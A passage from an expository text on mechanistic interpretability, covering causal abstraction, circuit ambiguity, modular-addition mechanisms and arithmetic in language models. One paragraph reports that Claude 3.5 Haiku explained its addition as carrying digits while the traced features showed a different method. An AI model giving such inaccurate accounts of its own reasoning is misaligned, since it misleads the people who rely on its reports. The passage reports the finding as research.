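An *interchange intervention* tests this translation by giving part of the network the values it would have had on another input. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so h₁ to h₄ are 0, 0, 0, 1 and y is 1, meaning no. On a second input, (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches, and the answer is again no. If we rerun the first input but set h₁ and h₂ to 1 and 0, their values on the second input, the four units become 1, 0, 0, 1, both k₁ and k₂ are 0, and the network's answer changes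 to yes. The algorithm predicts this change, because setting B₁ to 0 while B₂ is 0 makes them equal. Knowing only that both inputs give no would not be enough to predict it.

The test can also exclude an algorithm that gives all the right answers. An alternative algorithm might compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether the results agree. When inputs are only 0 or 1, it gives the same answers as the original algorithm, because both output yes exactly when an even number of inputs are on. (This is Minsky and Papert's parity problem for four points.) But all the hidden units are 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), although the first input equals the third only in the first case. No reading of the hidden units can therefore supply the alternative algorithm's first variable, so the network's causal structure rules out that algorithm even though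 its input-output function does not.

Trained networks rarely divide this neatly into groups of units. Atticus Geiger and others had earlier trained networks on a version of this task with richer objects, and found no way to match the algorithm's variables to groups of individual units. They succeeded after rotating a layer's activations, or describing the layer by new axes that each mix several units. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a "translation", any one-to-one redescription of the network's variables, before the grouping. They propose the principle "No Computation without Abstraction": a system implements a computation only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system.

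Geiger and colleagues use the principle to treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. If someone says the network answered no because only one pair matched, the abstraction supports this explanation by predicting what the network would have answered if either comparison had come out differently. But the abstraction doesn't determine whether the network computes AND or OR, because a map that assigns 1 to high values and a map that assigns 0 to them are both exact. When Geiger and colleagues discuss what internal states mean, they assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings.

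### When the mapping does the work

With no limit on translations, the principle excludes very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task matches any network under interchange interventions, given some suitable mapping, if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
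- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third conditions. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can assign them whatever values the algorithm would have computed from that input. If some pattern of activations leads to each output, the mapping can turn any intervention into a pattern that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The network then contributes little more than a record of its input and a way of producing outputs. The theorem does not apply to the small network above because that network loses information. Once a pair matches, no hidden unit records whether it was two 0s or two 1s. The theorem may apply to large networks, since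 Sutter and colleagues showed that untrained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second condition if one ignores rounding.

They also tested how easily three types of such mappings can be learned. The simplest matches variables to groups of individual units, the next allows rotations, and the most complex is a neural network that can also run backwards. They scored each by how often the network gave the answer the algorithm predicted after an interchange intervention.

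The first experiment used the matching-pairs task, with four numbers representing each object and 16 units in each layer of the network. With rotations, the score for the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the comparisons take place earlier. With the non-linear mapping, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons take place. The non-linear mapping scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random, untrained weights. But an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step stayed at about 50 per cent with every mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the mapping they used.

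The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names occur. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all sizes. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. The scores for rotations followed the model's performance much more closely.

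An untrained network has not learned a procedure for choosing the right name, so if it passes a test, passing that test is not by itself evidence that a network has learned one. The mappings also failed on test sentences with names they had not been trained on. This suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names, although in the other experiments they worked on unseen test inputs.

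Geiger and colleagues respond that the theorem can be good news, because it guarantees that someone can in principle control a network through the variables of any suitable algorithm. For a single, precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to count this as enough for implementation. But they admit that this conflicts with a common intuition, and give as an example a circuit for the matching-pairs task with two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit uses D₁. One can still translate the circuit into the two-comparison algorithm by defining B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. Setting B₁ to 0 then means both fixing D₁ at 0 and rewiring D₂ so that it is 1 exactly when the second pair does not match.

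Their second response concerns new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows. An algorithm lets us predict such successes only if the network carries it out as part of its normal processing, so that new inputs go through the same procedure. The mappings that failed on unfamiliar names did not meet this condition.

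### Many circuits, many readings

Sutter and colleagues obtained their surprising matches by using very powerful mappings, but many explanations can also fit a network when the mappings are simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list and test many candidate explanations. Their main example computes exclusive-or and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

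They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own and keeping the 85 that still got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with the units that feed into it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They did not count swaps of 0 and 1, so readings that differ only as AND and OR do in the voltage table would add to this total.

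So many interpretations are possible because a unit with graded activations has no built-in threshold between off and on. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If activations above 0.5 count as on, the unit computes OR, but if only those above 1.5 count, it computes AND. Both choices may be compatible with how later units use these activations.

Starting from algorithms did not produce a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that compute exclusive-or from simpler gates and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each algorithm. Testing all 56 such algorithms of the relevant depth might have produced more.

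As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not noticeably reduce it further. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

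These totals partly reflect generous counting. A network may contain the same computation twice, and then both explanations are correct. A part that works by itself may also contribute nothing when the whole network runs. The hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they assign different gates to the same units.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so researchers usually rank candidates by a faithfulness score. They keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the model, and measure how closely the outputs resemble the originals. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size that four standard search methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score on a standard measure agreed less often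 with the model's answers on new prompts. Replacing signals changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements. When Geng and colleagues restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96. Their standard for a better circuit is also behavioural, so it cannot distinguish two circuits that compute the same answers in different ways.

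*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents tools for this research, tested several search algorithms on the name task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model for which researchers had already published a circuit. Three of the algorithms found circuits that scored perfectly on one test of whether a circuit recovers the behaviour, but these included only 60 to 67 per cent of the published circuit's 15 main components. Only a direct comparison with the published circuit distinguished it from equally faithful alternatives, and most behaviours have no published circuit to compare against.

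### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017) had earlier addressed a similar problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applying standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip whose organisation engineers already knew. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. It had already been photographed and the connections of all 3,510 transistors traced, which produced a simulation that could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

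Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, but they belong to simple, general devices such as adders, so calling one a *Donkey Kong* transistor would misdescribe its function.

Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them was directly related to brightness. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But no method recovered the account engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic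 unit, and stores the result.

The study shows that a description can be complete enough to run the games without making the chip's organisation apparent. It does not prove that causal structure leaves the organisation undetermined, because the methods were crude and an engineer with the wiring diagram and enough patience could probably work out where the adders are. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, because the researcher would then have known which capacity each transistor contributed to.

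A later study of the same chip, *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), used the effects of disturbing single transistors as ground truth. It trained a model on one part of the chip to infer which transistors influence which, and tested it on another part. Even a perfect model would produce only a map of influences, and someone would still have to recognise which parts of the map form a circuit such as an adder.

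### What an internal state is about

Recognising that h₃ and h₄ track whether the second pair matches already goes beyond listing causes, because it identifies what they are about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, what it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both, so "curve feature" can mean either a group of units or the curves in a picture.

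Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe three ways of assigning content to a state. The least demanding requires only that the state carry information about something, as heart rate does about excitement. This usually leaves the content unclear. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object, and the texture of a surface. Information alone also doesn't explain error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image still has as much information about where things are, but reaches in the wrong direction.

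A stricter approach also requires the information to be useful and in a usable format. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, but later parts of the brain must process them extensively before they can easily use it. Whether information is useful depends on the goal. The texture of a maze's walls helps a rat looking for a place to climb out, but not one looking for food. The most demanding approach requires later parts of the system to use the state. D₁, for example, carries perfect information in a convenient format, but nothing in its circuit uses it.

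Geiger and colleagues adopt a test with three conditions: the state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. In the small network, h₃ and h₄ meet all three. Their values show whether the second pair matches, the network's answer depends on them, and setting both to 0 when the pair does not match makes the network treat it as a match. Calling this a misrepresentation assumes that the two units should track matching, and that standard comes from the task.

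### Narrowing the choice

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the number of admissible explanations, and most of them refer to function. The most popular is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This restriction has a mechanistic justification. The next layer begins by multiplying and adding, so it can readily use information that a linear map can extract. This justification relies on a part's causal role, but not on anyone's intentions or a history of selection.

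The limit to linear maps may be too strict or too loose. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way, so a linear search would miss part of what they do. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps of one common type can also combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers were looking for. In one of its tasks, a map made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

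Another proposal is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. Exclusive-or takes one step in a language that has a symbol for it and several in a language that has only AND, OR and NOT. The symbols that seem natural are often those that suit the task, so a functional description can influence which explanation seems simplest even if no one mentions it.

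Testing explanations on new inputs is more promising, because it would have exposed the mappings that memorised names. But somebody has to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. If a network can judge whether a price in dollars falls between two numbers, a price in Turkish lira seems a fair test, but a price in Roman numerals perhaps doesn't. Researchers can't determine this from the weights, because it depends on which ability they are trying to explain.

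If later parts of the network must use a state, idle states like D₁ are excluded, at least when the researcher considers only simple interventions. Geiger and colleagues argue that if she also allows the combined rewiring of D₁ and D₂, even that circuit meets all three of their conditions for representing that the first pair matches. So this remedy also needs a limit on mappings. It also brings back Cummins's causal-role functions, which depend on the analyst's choice of which capacity to explain.

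Some philosophers doubt that there should be only one answer. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a "One True Decomposition" of a network and would judge each way of dividing it by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. An engineer who wants to stop the leaflet chatbot from copying patients' mistakes may need a different division from a researcher who wants to predict its answers in another language. These purposes belong to the people studying the network, so this pluralism does not require the network to have purposes of its own. It also does not make every explanation acceptable, since a mapping that fits an untrained model and fails when the names change is of little use for prediction or repair.

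## What do the internal parts show that the task does not?

When a network gets every answer right on an exactly defined task, a researcher can't tell from its behaviour which procedure it uses. She has to examine its internal parts to find out. Arithmetic suits this kind of study because the right answers are undisputed and there are many ways to reach them.

### Addition on a dial

Much of this research concerns addition modulo a number, which is the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Their main network had one layer and was trained on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too.

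A programmer would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total were too large. Nanda and colleagues found that the network used trigonometry instead. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Turn each input into a point on a circle, so that a becomes (cos wa, sin wa) and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Combine the points with the school identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
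3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is a weighted sum of the two results from step 2.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores, and output the answer with the highest total.

An example is 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1. The numbers 0 to 4 lie 72 degrees apart on the circle, so 3 becomes (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 becomes (0.31, −0.95). The identities in step 2 give −0.81 for the cosine and 0.59 for the sine. These are the coordinates of the point at 144 degrees, which represents 2, so 2 gets the highest score.

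| Possible answer c | a + b − c | Score, cos(2π(a+b−c)/5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

No step subtracts 5. Going once round the circle leads back to the starting point, so 7 and 2 are the same place.

With a modulus of 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose a wrong answer. The main network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its two neighbours score about −2.

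Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervention. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs made its error much larger, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent. The trigonometric procedure therefore works better alone than the full network does, because the network's outputs also contain components that slightly increase the error. The account is not quite complete, since 79 of the 512 hidden units did not closely fit a formula with a single frequency. The formal result that many algorithms can fit one network still applies, but this account needs only a simple mapping, and the interventions could easily have contradicted it.

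### Changes that accuracy does not register

The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on new pairs, which it began to answer correctly only after around 10,000 training steps. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the network learned nothing for thousands of steps and then suddenly found the rule.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back through training and measure how much the network relied on them. For the first 1,400 steps, it memorised its training pairs. From then until about step 9,400, its error on both old and new pairs hardly changed, but deleting the five frequencies increasingly damaged its performance on the training pairs, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with trigonometry. Its performance on new pairs jumped between steps 9,400 and 14,000,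 as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the remaining memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not make this jump.

The network would have had similar test results at steps 2,000 and 9,000, although by step 9,000 it was close to solving the task. This is useful to know, but Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to measure, and they had no general way to predict when test performance would jump.

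### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues' procedure came to be known as the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether every network that learns modular addition uses it. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was standard. In the other, they fixed the attention, which controls how much information passes between input positions, so that it did not vary with the numbers being added. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles and reached perfect accuracy.

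The clock procedure adds two angles, for which it has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with fixed attention did something easier. It averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The regions around these lines look like slices, hence "pizza". This requires only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units compute easily. The score of an answer c is then

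|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first makes the pizza's score also depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Modulo 5, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. The pizza does worst when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, so a single pizza gives the two pairs the same scores, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

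The network compensated for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely for certain differences between the inputs. The standard network, which was equally accurate when both were intact, also made mistakes when reduced to one circle, but these did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

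Zhong and colleagues adjusted the attention gradually and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two procedures, as well as networks that seemed to combine them. They also found that only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy used circles at all. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later.

### One algorithm or two?

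These results challenged the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data arrive at similar solutions. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) defend the hypothesis by describing both procedures more abstractly. They base this description on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

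Although a prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, a hidden unit with a single frequency still responds to numbers that are close together on its own circle. At frequency 17, for example, numbers 7 apart are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 is 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. The unit might respond to 0, 7, 14 and 21 but not to 1. Each unit that responds narrows down the answer, and only the right answer fits all of them well. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

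McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By one of their theorems, five random frequencies modulo 59 are enough to give a 90 per cent probability that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score. For a modulus a thousand times as large, eleven are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically with the modulus, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable step for encoding the numbers, which used nearly every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why these networks differ.

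This abstract algorithm is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' account, because clock and pizza can be two mechanisms that carry out the same procedure (multiple realisation).

A second paper by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and concludes that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The researchers downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the networks' hidden units. In both, these inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from averaging two points. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with standard attention. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of mixing them first,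 had a different shape. It was a torus, which keeps the two circles separate and becomes the disc when flattened.

This disagreement is about the networks themselves, and measurement can settle it. Nanda and colleagues fitted the hidden units with products of waves, whereas the later work finds that the input to the first hidden layer is close to a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. The two published networks are "almost the same" in the shape of that layer, but they still differed on Zhong and colleagues' measure of how far the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. On a scale from 0 (the score depends only on the difference) to 1 (the score doesn't depend on the difference), the pizza network scored 0.17 and the supposed clock 0.85. An engineer who wants to know which sums will fail in a damaged network still needs this distinction, even if someone comparing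 algorithms doesn't.

### What the task suggests about the inside

A general description of a task can suggest the wrong mechanism. Modular addition can be described as sorting pairs of numbers into P classes, and neural collapse, a well-known account of trained classifiers, predicts that a network doing this will spread its classes over P − 1 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn a circle instead, which needs only two dimensions. The circle preserves the fact that 58 is next to 0 when the modulus is 59, which the description of the task as sorting leaves out.

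Researchers may need a more exact understanding of the task before they can interpret a network's weights. Networks also learn to *multiply* modulo a prime, and for some time their insides looked much messier, with nearly every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the researchers' choice of frequencies, which suited addition. Number theory provides a way to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2. The total, 5, leaves 1 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2, which is also what 12 leaves when divided by 5. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding the exponents.

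The trigonometric solution found in transformers that receive numbers as symbols also appears in an image generator trained on pictures of sums. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that the generator combines periodic features using the same trigonometric identities.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, so there is less reason to expect a tidy procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model's hidden units out of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. They then traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. To find out what an addition feature responds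 to, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Researchers found two parallel paths in a language model computing 36 + 59. On the approximate path, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5. The exact path alone would allow 85, 95 or 105, and the approximate path alone would allow anything roughly in the low nineties, so together they give 95.

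Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer, and it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the production of "95" in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the method the model had described. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations in its training text, while its own method came from whatever weight changes improved its predictions, and nothing in that training required the two to match.

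The reply is partly right. The exact path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as a schoolchild does, and 6 + 9 ends in 5. The evidence against carrying is also weaker than the evidence for the two paths. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their substitute for the model reproduces it imperfectly, so they could have missed something. Longer sums may also work differently. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account by Wen and colleagues in which wrong answers to ten-digit sums are often off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a boundary between digits. But the reply leaves out the approximate path, so someone who trusted it would look for the wrong kind of mistake.

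Looking inside the model also showed that its addition features are active outside addition problems. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year can be found by adding the volume number to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A list of the model's purposes would be unlikely to include dating journal volumes, and it would not show that this task uses the same feature as mental arithmetic. In Cummins's terms, the feature has a causal-role function in each of these capacities.

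An internal part can also help compute a result that never appears in the output. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, but features that respond to the rest of the expression cause later parts of the model to use the 9 as an intermediate result.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Two other groups studied arithmetic in open models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. They found that about 200 units in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. Many of these units responded to a simple pattern. One became active on subtractions whose answer was between 150 and 180 and slightly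 raised the scores of numbers in that range, which helped produce the answer 158 for 226 − 68. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues called the collection a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to an algorithm or a memory of particular sums.

Their automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one such rule. When they switched off all the units assigned to one rule, accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the other problems fell less. However, they chose the categories themselves, and they counted a unit as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule covered. They warn that researchers may impose human abstractions on a model in this way.

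Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well, together with a newer Llama. In their account, each model represents a number a by a value that grows with a, plus points on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one circle, this would trace out a helix, like a spring, as a increases. The circle of period 10 records the last digit, and the circle of period 2 records whether the number is even. To test the idea, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced its internal state for that number with the state their formula predicted for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's real internal state. Using a general statistical summary of the same size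 raised the score by 6.1, and using a polynomial raised it by 3.1. They also found that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J produce the helix for a + b, which later layers turn into an answer. They interpret this process as a version of the clock.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the network at different levels of detail. A unit that reads the circle of period 2 will be active for even numbers, so a plot of its activity will look like a heuristic about even numbers. Units that read the circle with the longer period or the straight part will look like heuristics about ranges. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku split the same information between them.

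| Account | What fixes the last digit | What fixes the approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A stored table of one-digit sums | A path for approximate sums |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Units that respond to remainders | Units that respond to ranges |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 | A straight line and a circle of period 100 |

One disagreement remains after this translation. Rotating points on circles would be a single operation that covers every pair of numbers, whereas a bag of heuristics would have separate rules for separate groups of problems, so one rule could be missing or weak while the others work. The step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b would settle the question, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they could not isolate it. Either a rotation or a stored table could produce that helix.

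The models' errors do not settle the question either. GPT-J got about a fifth of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums wrong. An exact rotation would make no errors, but a noisy one might. Nikankin and colleagues expected wrong answers where too few heuristics applied, but found that Llama3-8B had slightly more relevant units for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, these units pushed the right answer less strongly, which also looks like noise.

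A model may also use several methods together. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock could be one of them, and their formula for a + b accounted for less of the behaviour of the newer Llama. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues more generally that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. It treats rival accounts as competing summaries and compares how well they predict a model's answers, with and without interventions. It also defines its heuristics from the structure of the task, whereas Nikankin and colleagues started with the activity of individual units. Two researchers can therefore both report "heuristics" when one means a functional description and the other a mechanistic one.

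Another recent result is harder to dismiss as a difference in level of detail. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months by doing ordinary addition in base 10 and then converting the result, rather than by counting directly around a cycle of 24, 7 or 12 positions. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. The same set of just 28 units contributes to the addition step for all three kinds of question. The two methods give the same answers, but they imply different results for an intervention that changes the intermediate 14.

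### The same picture from different networks

Even when a network's answers are correct, the procedure it uses may affect what it can learn next. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that produce the same single picture but came about in different ways. Some evolved through an open-ended process in which small changes accumulated without a fixed target. Others were trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. Because these networks only draw, researchers can display what each hidden unit contributes as a picture. The evolved networks were built from orderly, meaningful parts, while the parts of the trained networks were jumbled.

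The paper's name for the jumble is "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if it stores information in several unconnected pieces when it could store that information once. It is entangled if parts that ought to be independent interfere with each other. Suppose two networks draw the same symmetrical face. The first computes one half and mirrors it. The second computes the left and right halves separately, and some of the units that shape the left eye also affect the chin. One adjustment may be enough to enlarge the eyes in the first network. The second needs two matching adjustments, plus a third to repair the chin. Inspecting the original picture would not reveal this difference.

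*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues in causal terms that two networks can be equivalent on everything observed so far and still respond differently to interventions. Further training is a large intervention because it changes many weights at once. If the hypothesis is right, a fractured network should need more examples to learn a variation on what it already does, and be more likely to damage old abilities in the process.

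So far the hypothesis is well supported only for small networks that draw pictures. Even there, the networks being compared differ in more than their final representations, because only the evolved ones had a long history of drawing other pictures. The arithmetic results suggest that ordinary training does not always produce disorganised representations. Training removed the memorised answers from Nanda and colleagues' network and left a method based on five frequencies, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same addition feature for sums, tables and citations. However, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important units for each arithmetic operation served only that operation. Some of this specialisation may be necessary, and some may be the duplication that the hypothesis predicts. Retraining such a model on a slightly altered operation and counting the examples it needs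 would test this more directly than measuring the model's accuracy again.

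## What does the task or purpose show that the parts do not?

Someone who could inspect every weight of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, might have found that it decoded one simple cipher much better than another. They would not have found the reason in the weights. GPT-4 was better at the first cipher because people on internet forums use it far more often than the second.

### Predicting mistakes from the training problem

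In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) inferred that language models should have uneven abilities of this kind. They reasoned from the problem a model is trained to solve, an approach they call teleological. They describe the problem by its task (predicting the next word), its examples (internet text) and the computational tools available (a neural network).

The approach comes from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and has to find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on buried food. Adaptations to an old problem can also leave traces when the body is used for a new one. The human spine evolved for life on four legs, which seems to contribute to back pain now that people walk on two. McCoy and colleagues expected to find similar traces, or "embers",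 when people use language models for tasks other than predicting text.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In rot-13, which uses a shift of 13, "well" becomes "jryy". Forum members use rot-13 to post puzzle hints that nobody will read by accident, and it is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. A person who can undo one shift can undo any other. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

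The approach also predicts that a model will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. Given an enciphered message, the model should produce the output with the highest probability given that input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

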